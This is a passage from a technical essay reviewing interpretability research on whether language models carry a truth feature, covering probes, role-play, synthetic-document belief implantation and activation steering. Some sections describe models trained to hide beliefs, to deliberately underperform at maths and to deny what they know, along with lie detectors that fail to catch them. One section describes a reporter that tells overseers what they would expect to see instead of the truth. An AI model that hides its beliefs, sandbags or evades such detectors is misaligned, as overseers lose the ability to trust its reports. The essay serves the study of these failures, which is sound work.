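On these labels, a perfect detector of whether a statement suits the role would score 1, while a perfect detector of literal truth would score 0, because it would rank every lie above every compliant statement. Scores against opposite labels add up to 1, so the probes' score of 0.55 is equivalent to 0.45 for literal truth, and both are close to chance. If the probes had measured truth regardless of who was speaking, they would have scored far below 0.55.

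The literal truth does not seem to disappear under the instruction. A probe trained on the dishonest speaker's statements scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. It had learned to give false statements high scores, and it ranked ordinary false statements above true ones more often than not. With its sign reversed, it would score 0.72. Some of what distinguishes true from false statements is therefore the same in both settings.

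*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result compatible with this in two chat models. Linear probes could predict whether a model was supposed to answer "True" or "False", both when the prompt asked for honesty and when it asked for deception. As in Jayabahu's game, this shows that the information remains available, but not whether the model represents the truth or the prescribed answer.

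Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all their data at once, and it did well everywhere, including on sycophancy and the dishonest speaker. They take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists, which is reasonable for sycophancy. But to do well on the dishonest speaker, the same probe had to give true statements lower scores than false ones. Its direction therefore measures something closer to "this is what the speaker should say". That is not truth in Tarski's sense, because the scores are higher for true statements when the speaker is ordinary and for false statements when the speaker is dishonest.

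A linear probe could not do this by combining a truth signal with a signal for "dishonest speaker". The speaker signal would shift the scores of all that speaker's statements by the same amount, so true statements would still score higher than false ones. The activations must also contain information about whether each statement suits its speaker. The joint probe's success is therefore evidence that models represent the speaker's role, but it does not show whether they also represent truth.

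### Does a model that plays Darwin believe what Darwin believed?

Asking a model to play someone whose beliefs are out of date gives a cleaner test, because the role does not involve lying. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used ten historical figures and five general types of person from various periods. For each, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed, such as Darwin's view that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They scaled truth-probe scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1.

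Llama-3.3-70B played the characters convincingly. After training on 300 answers in character, it identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe's score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05 on the truth scale, to 0.43. Prompting alone also changed the score very little. When a challenger asked whether the model was sure, it defended these beliefs only 14% of the time, often backing down without leaving the role. If the probe only tracked what the current speaker believes, the scores for these beliefs should have moved close to 1.

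The role did have some effect. The character's own false beliefs scored consistently higher than false statements the character would reject. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction separating these two kinds of falsehood is almost perpendicular to the truth direction, which suggests that the model represents a character's beliefs separately from truth. However, they measured the angle with ordinary cosine similarity, which Ying and colleagues showed can make closely related probes look unrelated.

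Deeper training moved the signal further. One method trains a model on a written description of a character's outlook and on its reflections in that character. This raised the signal for the character's false beliefs by 0.12, and the model then defended those beliefs 62% of the time. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The signal for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's own outlook. The probe may instead follow the default assistant's point of view, which misalignment training alters but role-play does not. Under either explanation, the signal does not simply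 follow the current speaker.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found larger effects. They fitted a direction that separated correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers. Correct and incorrect answers then swapped sides along the direction. They suspected that the direction had tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data and fitted a new direction.

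The new direction still reversed in some conversations, including one in which the model discussed its own consciousness and another in which it made mystical claims about chakras and finally described itself as a god. Answers to questions about these topics switched sides, while answers about basic science stayed roughly where they were. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the signal reversed with each change of role. The signal changed much less when the model's earlier reply was a science-fiction story, even one about a language model becoming conscious. Speaking in a role therefore seems to affect the signal more than telling a story that is plainly fiction.

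Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows. A simpler explanation for some of their questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?", is that the correct answer depends on who "you" is. If the model is speaking as a conscious character, "yes" is true of that character, just as "I am a doctor" is true only when said by a doctor. Someone applying the human concept of truth would also change their verdict here. Questions about chakras that do not mention the speaker are harder to explain this way, so the reversal on those questions is better evidence that the speaker has influenced the signal.

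The two studies agree that a role barely changes how a model represents general facts, even after many turns. They disagree about subjects on which the role takes a position, where Sturgeon and colleagues found a small shift and Lampinen and colleagues found a complete reversal. The studies differ in their models, conversation lengths and choice of questions, among other things, so it is not yet clear which result is more typical.

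### Probes built from personas

If models represent types of speaker, researchers could use that information directly. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), Mahadik and Skapars had Llama-3.2-3B answer the same set of questions while playing different characters, some deceptive, such as a spin doctor, and others honest, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character and used PCA to find the directions along which the characters differed most. The first direction separated deceptive characters from honest ones. A similar procedure separated flatterers from critics.

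They then reduced each new activation to its positions along three of these directions and trained probes on those three numbers. Across ten sets of examples of deception and sycophancy, these probes usually transferred better from one set to another than probes trained on the full activations, but they sometimes did worse on new examples from the set they were trained on. Using fewer numbers can itself prevent a probe from learning quirks of a small dataset, so Mahadik and Skapars also compared their method with random directions and directions taken from the datasets. They reported broadly similar results for an 8-billion-parameter model.

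This supports the claim that models represent what sort of character is speaking and that this representation helps predict behaviour. We can learn little from it about how models represent the truth of individual statements, because a deceptive answer can consist entirely of true sentences, and the deceptive characters here deceived mainly by leaving things out. A more direct test of the persona interpretation would measure how well the same three numbers separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia". If they did so as well as an ordinary truth probe, the two signals might be the same; otherwise, the truth probe must be detecting something else.

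### People use the same shortcuts

If a model's signal depended partly on who is speaking or on how familiar a statement sounds, that would not clearly distinguish it from human judgement. People also rely on sources they trust, and they tend to rate a statement as truer once they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino demonstrated the effect in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977). In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, students rated how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true. Some statements appeared in every session, and the others were new each time. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, but not for the new ones. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition can raise the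 ratings even of statements that contradict what people know, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear.

People can be misled by familiarity or a trusted source and still have a concept of truth, because they use these cues as evidence that something is true without taking "true" to mean "familiar". Someone who confuses a sari with a kilt will normally accept the correction after looking the words up, and say that their earlier judgement was false all along. We should therefore ask whether a model can also treat these cues as evidence that better information can override.

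Given the comparison with people, a probe whose score shifts somewhat when a statement is familiar or comes from an expert doesn't count against a shared concept of truth. A probe that stops distinguishing true from false statements when someone pretends to be dishonest does, because people can follow what a liar is saying and still know which of the liar's statements are true. The factual probes of Ying and colleagues failed in this way, although the activations still held some of the information needed to tell true statements from false ones.

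### Can a truth concept come from modelling speakers?

The origin of a concept does not settle what the concept is. Children learn most of what they know from other people, and noticing that some people are more reliable than others may well help them learn the difference between saying something and its being so. Similarly, training to predict many different speakers could lead a network to track the facts, since it is hard to tell who is reliable without something to compare their statements with. The network's truth signal could therefore have originated in modelling speakers without being just a judgement about them.

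A model of the speaker would rule out a concept of truth only if the network had nothing beyond its judgement about speakers. The evidence makes that unlikely for simple facts. The arithmetic networks computed the true answer even when an untruthful agent was speaking, the sentences about cities contain no clue to the speaker except their content, and Llama's signal mostly persisted when the model played Darwin. But a model of the speaker can still affect the signal, and a probe trained only on plain facts may pick up a mixture of the two.

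A signal that doesn't depend on who is speaking can still depend on opinion. The one-layer model memorises the attribute that most often follows each subject in its training data, then checks statements against it. If most of the examples had given Rome as the capital of France, the same cancellation would have marked "Rome" as true and "Paris" as false, whoever was speaking.

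## Does the feature track what people believe or what the model itself relies on?

A network that learns its facts from text mostly learns what people have written down as fact, so its truth feature might follow consensus truth. It might instead follow the model's world model, which is the information about how things are that the model relies on for its predictions, whether or not people agree with it. The two overlap heavily because text is the model's main source of information. They can still differ, for example when a model combines facts from several texts and reaches a conclusion that nobody has written down.

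### Why settled facts cannot tell the two apart

To train or test a probe, researchers need sentences whose truth they know and the model should know too. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this excludes claims about free will, Keynesian economics or the benefits of multivitamins, although these are the sort of questions on which we would most like to know what a model has concluded. For the remaining sentences, truth, scientific acceptance, the beliefs of most Westerners and the results of a quick online search all agree, so researchers cannot use the labels to tell which of these a probe tracks.

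Researchers sometimes define truthfulness in terms of what people believe. Joshi and colleagues, for instance, count a text as truthful if it agrees with most experts. This is a sensible way to label data, but a probe that matches the labels perfectly may be detecting expert agreement rather than truth.

A standard way to find out what people believe, as opposed to what they would say in company, is to pay them for accurate forecasts, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe. A person who gives a claim the probability *x* earns 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. Suppose Ana thinks a popular claim has a 20% chance of being true. She can expect to earn 84 cents if she reports 0.2, but only 35 cents if she goes along with popular opinion and reports 0.9. This doesn't work for language models, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it, so researchers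 look inside them instead.

To learn anything from a probe, they need cases like these, where the two readings differ:

| Statement | True? | Do people accept it? | What a well-informed model relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | True |
| People use only 10% of their brains | No | Many do, but experts don't | False |
| A theorem that only the model can prove | Yes | No settled view | True |
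| The number of stars in the Milky Way is even | Unknown | No settled view | Undecided |
| A falsehood that thousands of added training documents present as fact | No | No | Probably true |
| A mistake that all experts make and the model has learned from them | No | Yes | True |

A probe for consensus would match the third column, and a probe for the world model would match the fourth. No probe could match the second column in every row, because a model's activations cannot reveal a mistake that the model has no information about.

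One response is to define truth relative to the model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* counts a statement φ as true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ, where K is the model's internal knowledge and ζ is a threshold, and as false if the probability of its negation reaches a separate threshold. Other statements are neither. With both thresholds at 0.9, "the number of stars is even" would be neither true nor false for a model that gave it a probability of 0.5. This clearly defines the world-model reading, but a researcher applying it still has to find out what K contains.

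### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the same problem with a thought experiment. An AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera, and part of the AI predicts what the camera will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, the video would look normal, but the predictor could still contain the information that the diamond is gone.

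The people therefore train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal activations. They can only train it on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's information about the vault and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and gives that answer.

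The direct translator and the human simulator both give the right answer whenever people can judge correctly. If a thief steals the diamond but the camera still shows it in place, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, so it cannot work out for itself what a human would conclude. It can predict this only if the model already represents it. That might be unlikely in a model that predicts video, but a language model learns from human writing, and representing what people would say helps it predict that writing. The simplicity of linear probes is therefore less reassuring for language models than it might be for other kinds of models.

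### Burns's guess and two replies

In December 2022, Collin Burns, lead author of the paper on contrast-consistent search, guessed that language models of the time had features corresponding very roughly to "what a human would say is true", and nothing more. Burns thought superhuman models would probably also represent what they themselves took to be true.

The reason was that this would help with prediction. Suppose a prompt contains a series of questions that no human can answer, each followed by the correct answer. A good enough model should expect the next answer to be correct too, and it would have to use its own information to predict that answer. Representing whether a statement is true would then be useful, much as representing the sentiment of a text already is.

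Burns expected a model to have only a few features that behave like truth. For a typical question, it would help the model to represent whether an answer is true and whether people would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates would think so. Researchers could search for one feature that obeys the logic of truth, then for another that also does but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Picking the right one would take little information, since ten yes-or-no facts can single out one candidate from 1,024.

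Questions that no human can answer would help distinguish a feature that tracks human opinion from one that the model itself relies on. On these questions, the first should give a probability close to 50%, and the second a probability close to 0% or 100%.

Burns was about 75–80% confident that future models would represent the truth of such statements in an accessible way, or that developers could easily modify them to do so. Most of that confidence came from the second possibility. One worry was that a model might have superhuman information without connecting it to sentences. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, plays board games at a superhuman level, but its concepts have no link to language. Burns also acknowledged that the 2022 experiments did not show that anyone could separate a model's beliefs from what a human would say.

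Christiano agreed with much of this but doubted that the pattern would extend beyond human knowledge. Training on human text ties a model's information to the sentences people use, but if a model understands something that no human does, it is less clear why the truth of an English sentence about it would have a simple representation. Christiano thought the crucial question was whether reporting the truth is simpler than using the same knowledge to give whatever answers score best in training. He thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth is simpler, at least for some time after models pass human level.

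Farquhar and colleagues rejected the claim that there would be only a few candidates. A model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs would satisfy much of the logic of truth.

The number of candidates may matter less than this disagreement suggests, because ten well-chosen questions could narrow down a thousand of them. Choosing the questions is more difficult. Hard questions rule out a feature that tracks human opinion only if people are undecided, and people often have firm views on questions they cannot answer. Mathematicians expect many conjectures to be true long before anyone proves them. Hard questions would also fail to rule out a feature that tracks what a superhuman author would write.

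### Popular myths and outdated science

Questions about common misconceptions can help distinguish a feature that tracks truth from one that tracks popular opinion. In the TruthfulQA experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, probes trained without labels did poorly at identifying correct answers in Chinchilla until the prompt warned against myths. This shows that correctness was not the most prominent feature under the plain prompt, but it doesn't show that popular opinion was the most prominent one.

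Expert consensus could explain even a perfect score on such questions, because the answer key comes from experts and the internet contains many pages that debunk popular myths.

Outdated science is a somewhat harder test because experts once accepted it. The results of Sturgeon and colleagues imply that claims such as "the luminiferous aether exists" scored about 0.38 in Llama-3.3-70B before any character training, on a scale from false (0) to true (1). Past acceptance seems to explain little of this score, because when the model played historical characters, falsehoods the characters would have rejected scored nearly as high as falsehoods on the same topics that they believed. The outdated claims may score higher because they are more plausible than the falsehoods that set the bottom of the scale, such as those placing a city in the wrong country.

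The truth signal is therefore not a tally of everything people have ever written. It could still follow current consensus, because today's experts also reject the aether.

### Implanting a false belief

Another way to separate a model's information from human opinion is to train the model on something false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 claims in *Believe It or Not*. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world where it was true and had a language model generate documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

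To test whether the training had changed the truth signal, they fitted a probe to true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and applied it to questions about the implanted claim. They counted the training as successful only if the probe scored the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. They also trained an adversarial probe on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to tell implanted falsehoods from real facts.

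| Kind of claim | Example | Did the ordinary probe score it as true? | Could the adversarial probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | Usually |
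| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Not for the most blatant ones | Usually |

The ordinary probe's results rule out a feature that follows what people actually think, because hardly anyone believes that Roman concrete absorbs methane. But the 40,000 documents written for the experiment treated the claim as accepted, so the feature could still follow consensus as it appears in the training text.

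Prompting had a similar effect on the probe, and this result is harder to reconcile with the world-model reading. Slocum and colleagues tried 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the most effective one. The ordinary probe then scored most of the false claims as true, even though the model often abandoned those claims when another model argued against them. The signal can therefore follow what the current text presents as fact, without a lasting change in what the model relies on. Asking a model to play Darwin had much less effect, perhaps because a role gives the model no argument that Darwin was right.

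The adversarial probe's results could mean that the model still had some record that the less plausible claims were false, but the probe may instead have detected the style of the generated documents. Slocum and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations by implanting 20 true claims as well as 20 false ones and testing each probe on a topic it had not been trained on. But they found that one of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The generated documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

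A consensus feature can only track the consensus up to the date when the model's training data end, and the claims about recent events illustrate this limit. Slocum and colleagues mostly chose surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and implanted the claim that the event had not happened. The original model already leaned towards these false versions.

One of their results suggests that a model can distinguish common opinion from its own conclusion. They trained Qwen3-32B on documents that gave 450°F, instead of 350°F, as the right temperature for baking cakes. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F. It could not have reached that answer from a record of consensus alone, although the training documents may have mentioned the usual advice and rejected it.

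### Four invented worlds

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment. They created four sets of documents about why people use AI assistants, each describing a different invented world. Most users want to help other people in one world, to exploit other people in another, to advance their own legitimate goals in a third, and simply to get a task done in the fourth.

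Each of the four sets contained 12,358 training documents, and each document had a counterpart in the other three sets with the same format, outline, names and example task. For example, a product manager drafts a strategy document in all four versions, to make a product accessible to disabled people in one, and to earn a promotion, meet a deadline or deceive the company's executives in the others. Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each set, with three runs per set.

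Before this training, they fitted a truth direction to the original model, using only sentences about city locations and Spanish vocabulary, along with the negations of those sentences. They followed the method of Bürger and colleagues, which separates the general truth direction from the one that flips under negation. They then froze the direction, so they could not have adjusted it to suit the invented worlds.

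Each copy's activations placed the claims of its own world further towards "true" than the claims of the other three worlds. This also held for nine separate supporting claims about each world, such as that the typical user is acting on someone else's behalf, so the result did not depend on one wording. When Kumar and colleagues negated the claims, the score for a copy's own world fell and the scores for the other worlds rose, as expected, in all 12 cases they could test.

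A frozen direction can stop working when training rearranges a model. In the deepest character training by Sturgeon and colleagues, the new truth direction had an average cosine of only 0.40 with the original one, and only a newly fitted probe gave lower scores to modern truths that the character would have rejected. Kumar and colleagues checked for this problem by testing the frozen direction on ordinary true and false statements in each of 15 models. It still separated the two, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00.

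The experiment shows that the direction responds to what a particular model has learned. It cannot be a fixed record of human opinion from the original training, because the four kinds of copy had the same original training but ended up with different scores.

It is less clear that the direction reflects a world model rather than a new textual consensus. The descriptions the documents were based on stated why people use AI, but also that independent analyses had confirmed the finding and that later work treated it as settled. Many of the documents are written as textbook chapters, encyclopedia articles and research papers. A copy trained on the exploitative world therefore learned both that most users exploit others and that experts agree they do, so both readings predict the same scores.

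The copies' behaviour gives the world-model reading some support. Kumar and colleagues had them play a game in which a player with $10 can send some of it to a partner. The amount triples, and the partner may return a share. After seeing ten earlier exchanges in which the partner had returned little, the copies from the exploitative world sent an average of $0.08 to a person, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much came back. They also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. Merely recording expert opinion about AI users would not obviously change how the copies treat an unfamiliar person. However, something other than the truth direction may have caused the shift in behaviour.

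A sharper experiment would use documents that report a consensus and also give strong evidence against it. A consensus feature should then score the consensus claim high, while a world-model feature should score it low. But models don't always learn what a text asserts. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Mayne and colleagues in which models adopted claims that their training documents explicitly marked as false. If that happened here, a high score for the consensus claim would support neither reading.

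What people believe and what the model relies on may also not differ sharply for facts that the model has only read about. Slocum and colleagues cite evidence that when training texts conflict, models tend to adopt the more frequent claim or the one from sources that look more trustworthy. A world model built this way is a kind of weighted consensus. To separate the two, researchers need facts that the model has inferred, or facts on which there is no consensus.

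### Secrets on which there is no consensus

In *Did you lie?* (June 2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute tested detectors on facts of this second kind. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of deliberately underperforming at maths or an assumption about the user. One model treated every user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and used the feminine form, "allée". When asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender. The public has no shared belief about an anonymous user's gender, so a feature that tracks widely accepted claims would not help detect this lie.

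Cooney and colleagues compared these models with ordinary models prompted to lie about trivia. They scored the lie detectors by AUROC and by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on either measure.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: trivia → hidden beliefs | AUROC: trivia → hidden beliefs |
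|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive statements | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe applied when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The AUROC scores are less discouraging than the balanced accuracy. Both probes still gave lies higher scores than honest answers more often than not, so some of the failure came from the thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues had set to give few false alarms on ordinary text.

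These detectors test for lying, and a model could have a good truth feature that none of them uses. The first and third detectors also did badly when a model learned the secret about gender from a prompt rather than from training, so they may just be poor at detecting this sort of lie. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a world-model feature, but it is a strong reason not to assume that a detector that works on well-known facts will also work on a model's private information.

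It is also difficult to establish what the models believed. Cooney and colleagues looked for the hidden belief in each model's written reasoning, then checked whether it affected new tasks. The two models based on Qwen 3.6 that had an assumption about gender acted on it in 78% of new scenarios. An earlier model of this kind, which other researchers had trained to treat users as women, assumed they were men 23% of the time. But checking for a hidden belief is a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies that are detectable in some way. A language model that read the written reasoning got a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected examples whose reasoning showed the belief.

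### Questions that no human could answer

The test Burns imagined needs a model that can settle questions no human has settled, and AI systems have begun to do this in mathematics. A researcher with access to such a model could collect statements that it can prove or disprove but that were still open at its training cutoff. The researcher would then fit a probe to ordinary facts, apply it to these statements and compare its scores with the proofs. If the probe follows consensus, the scores should be middling or match the experts' guesses. If it follows the world model, the scores should separate the true statements from the false ones.

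Famous conjectures are not the best test cases, though. A model may need a very long chain of reasoning to settle one, so the answer would not be in its activations when it only reads the statement. If the researcher applies the probe after the model has written out a proof, a mathematician who read the same text would also accept the conclusion, so a human simulator and a direct translator would again agree.

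Predictions would work better, such as the outcome of an experiment that has not been run yet. If a model can predict such outcomes more accurately than specialists without writing out its reasoning, a probe that tracks human opinion should still do no better than the specialists. The results would later provide the labels.

### Why both answers are awkward for the optimistic inference

If the feature follows consensus, it represents a concept that models share with humans, but that concept is what people accept rather than what is true. Such a feature would also be little evidence for natural abstractions, since a network could learn it by imitating human writing, regardless of how the world is structured.

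If the feature follows the model's world model, it is closer to truth, because it can match the facts when popular opinion is wrong. But any good predictor needs information about how things are, even a Go-playing system that has never processed a sentence. Finding this information in a language model would therefore be evidence of something like belief, not of a concept of truth that matches ours. The match would be hardest to confirm for facts that no human knows, because people could not check whether the feature was right about them, and Christiano doubted that the feature would have a simple form in such cases.

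The optimistic inference holds only if the model represents both what people accept and how things are, and treats the first as fallible evidence about the second. Qwen's reasoning about cake temperatures looks a little like this, although its conclusion was false. Researchers could test for this kind of representation by applying one probe to pairs of sentences such as "Most people think that cakes bake best at 350°F" and "Cakes bake best at 350°F". If a model relies on 450°F but still has the information that most people disagree, the first sentence should score as true and the second as false.

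## Does the model use the feature when it answers?

Most experiments so far read a model's activations without changing them. They can show that an activation contains information about truth, but not that this information affects what the model writes. A probe may pick out a combination of activation values that the model's later layers don't use. The information could be left over from an earlier step or a by-product of something else the model computes.

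*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed this with BERT, a Google model that predicts words in a sentence. A linear probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Removing information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun, cut that accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across six properties of this kind, a probe's accuracy did not indicate how much BERT relied on the property.

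### Steering and erasing

Researchers test for use by changing the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a direction *d* to an activation *h*, or subtracts it, with a strength α:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*.

Erasing removes whatever the activation contains along that direction:

*h*′ = *h* − [*u* · (*h* − μ)]*u*,

where *u* is *d* rescaled to length 1 and μ is the average activation. In the toy example with four city sentences, the truth direction was (1, 1). Adding it to the activation for "Paris is in Australia", (2, 1), gives (3, 2), which is the activation for "Paris is in France". Erasing it turns both activations into (2.5, 1.5), so they still differ from the Tokyo ones but no longer show which Paris sentence is true.

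If the model relies on the direction, erasing it should change the model's answers, but some erasure tests don't measure those answers. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) erased a correctness direction in five models, after which probes did no better than chance. The paper calls the direction necessary, but this result shows only that it was necessary for the probes.

Any large change to an activation can disrupt a model, so researchers repeat the test with random directions. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions to erase one grammatical property, and BERT's accuracy fell to 7%. But removing 738 random directions cut it to 12%, so most of the damage had little to do with grammar. Erasing part-of-speech information cut accuracy to 61.9%, while removing random directions instead left it at 89.7%, so most of that drop came from the erased information.

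When a steering experiment uses a random direction as a control, that direction should have the same length as the real one. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out that in a space with 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one under study, so the control disturbs the model while leaving the feature nearly unchanged. This control cannot rule out that the real direction affects answers through something that accompanies truth, such as a tendency to say "yes".

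### Changing a model's verdicts

Marks and Tegmark first tested which activations affect the model's answer. They gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by "This statement is:". Then they copied in activations, one at a time, from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Three groups of activations made the answer "TRUE" more likely: those at the city's name, those at the statement's last word and full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. They chose the second group for steering because its position suggests that it summarises the whole statement.

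They then took directions from probes trained on other data and used them to steer verdicts on Spanish translations. They added the direction to false statements and subtracted it from true ones, by the amount that would make an average false training statement look like an average true one to the probe. Let *D* be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, the effect is

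(*D* after steering − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements).

If *D* is normally −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones, and steering raises it to +0.56 for false statements, the effect is 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means steering makes the model accept false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones.

| Source of the direction | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
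|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City sentences and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City sentences and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first row is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because a direction derived only from sentences about cities almost reversed the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary. The second row confirms that accurate decoding doesn't guarantee use, since the logistic-regression probes sorted the Spanish sentences about as well but had much less influence in the smaller model.

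The direction in the last row came from non-factual passages that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, yet it still had a large effect. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish sentences, so part of the effect in the first row may not be specific to truth. Steering the model's verdicts on the negated Spanish sentences would help to separate the two, because the correlation there is −0.89.

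The prompt also asked whether each statement was true, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the direction when a question doesn't mention truth.

### Changing answers to ordinary questions

An influential early experiment did use ordinary questions. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained probes on LLaMA-7B's attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes, usually 48, and shifted their outputs towards "true" for every token the model wrote. Alpaca's score on TruthfulQA for answers that were both true and informative rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. LLaMA-7B's score rose from 30.5% to 42.3%, while shifting the outputs in a random direction raised it only to 31.2%.

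The direction clearly affected the model's answers, but the model may have been using something other than truth. A general shift towards scepticism would also raise the score on questions that invite misconceptions. With stronger steering, the model more often replied "I have no comment". Gains on other tests were smaller, such as an increase from 35.7% to 40.2% on a broad exam of academic knowledge.

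Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern in more recent models. Their probe detected correct TruthfulQA answers in Qwen2-7B with an AUROC of 0.94. Steering the model along the probe's direction changed its error rate from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while steering along random and perpendicular directions changed it by less than one percentage point. The model therefore uses something along this direction, but it was still wrong about half the time at the best setting.

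Ying and colleagues compared general and specific truth directions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They steered the model at one layer and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Directions specific to one domain raised the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.05 on average, but the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the model had originally favoured a correct answer by 3 to 1, these changes would make the odds about 3.15 to 1 and 2.8 to 1. Effects this small need to be compared with the effects of steering along random directions, which Ying and colleagues do not report. Steering also did little when the model initially favoured the wrong answer, so the specific directions mostly strengthened its preference for answers it already had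 right. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

Ying and colleagues' suggestion that the general direction merely combines specific ones cannot fully explain the harm it does. The effects of small shifts roughly add up, so a sum of helpful directions should also help. At least one component must therefore be harmful, and sycophancy is the most likely one. Ying and colleagues included sycophantic answers when they fitted the general direction, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.

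The test may also be poorly suited to a general truth feature. Marks and Tegmark steered activations at the end of a complete statement, which is either true or false. A question isn't true or false, so it isn't obvious why moving its activations towards "true" should favour one answer over another. In Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer model, the truth signal affects how confidently the model predicts the next fact, but the fact itself comes from memory.

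### A cone of directions

*From Directions to Cones* reports much larger effects. The researchers asked five Qwen and Gemma models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements and trained sets of one to five perpendicular directions to switch the answers. Adding a direction had to turn "No" into "Yes" for false statements, and erasing it had to turn "Yes" into "No" for true ones, with little effect on unrelated tasks. A cone consists of every combination

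λ₁*v*₁ + … + λₖ*v*ₖ, with no λ below zero,

where the *v*s are the trained directions. The researchers tested 64 random combinations from each cone. In Qwen2.5-7B, these switched all the answers even with five directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 100% with two directions to 27% with five.

The training did not distinguish truth from assent, so the result does not establish the usual interpretation that several independent directions mediate truthful answers and that truth has a richer structure than a single line. A direction that meant "say yes" would also produce "Yes" when added, could produce "No" when erased, and would have little effect on tasks such as summarising a text. With unrestricted output, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions are not tied to particular English words, but assent could also carry over between languages. Asking "Is this statement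 false?" would be a simple check, since a shift towards truth should then produce "no".

### When steering misleads

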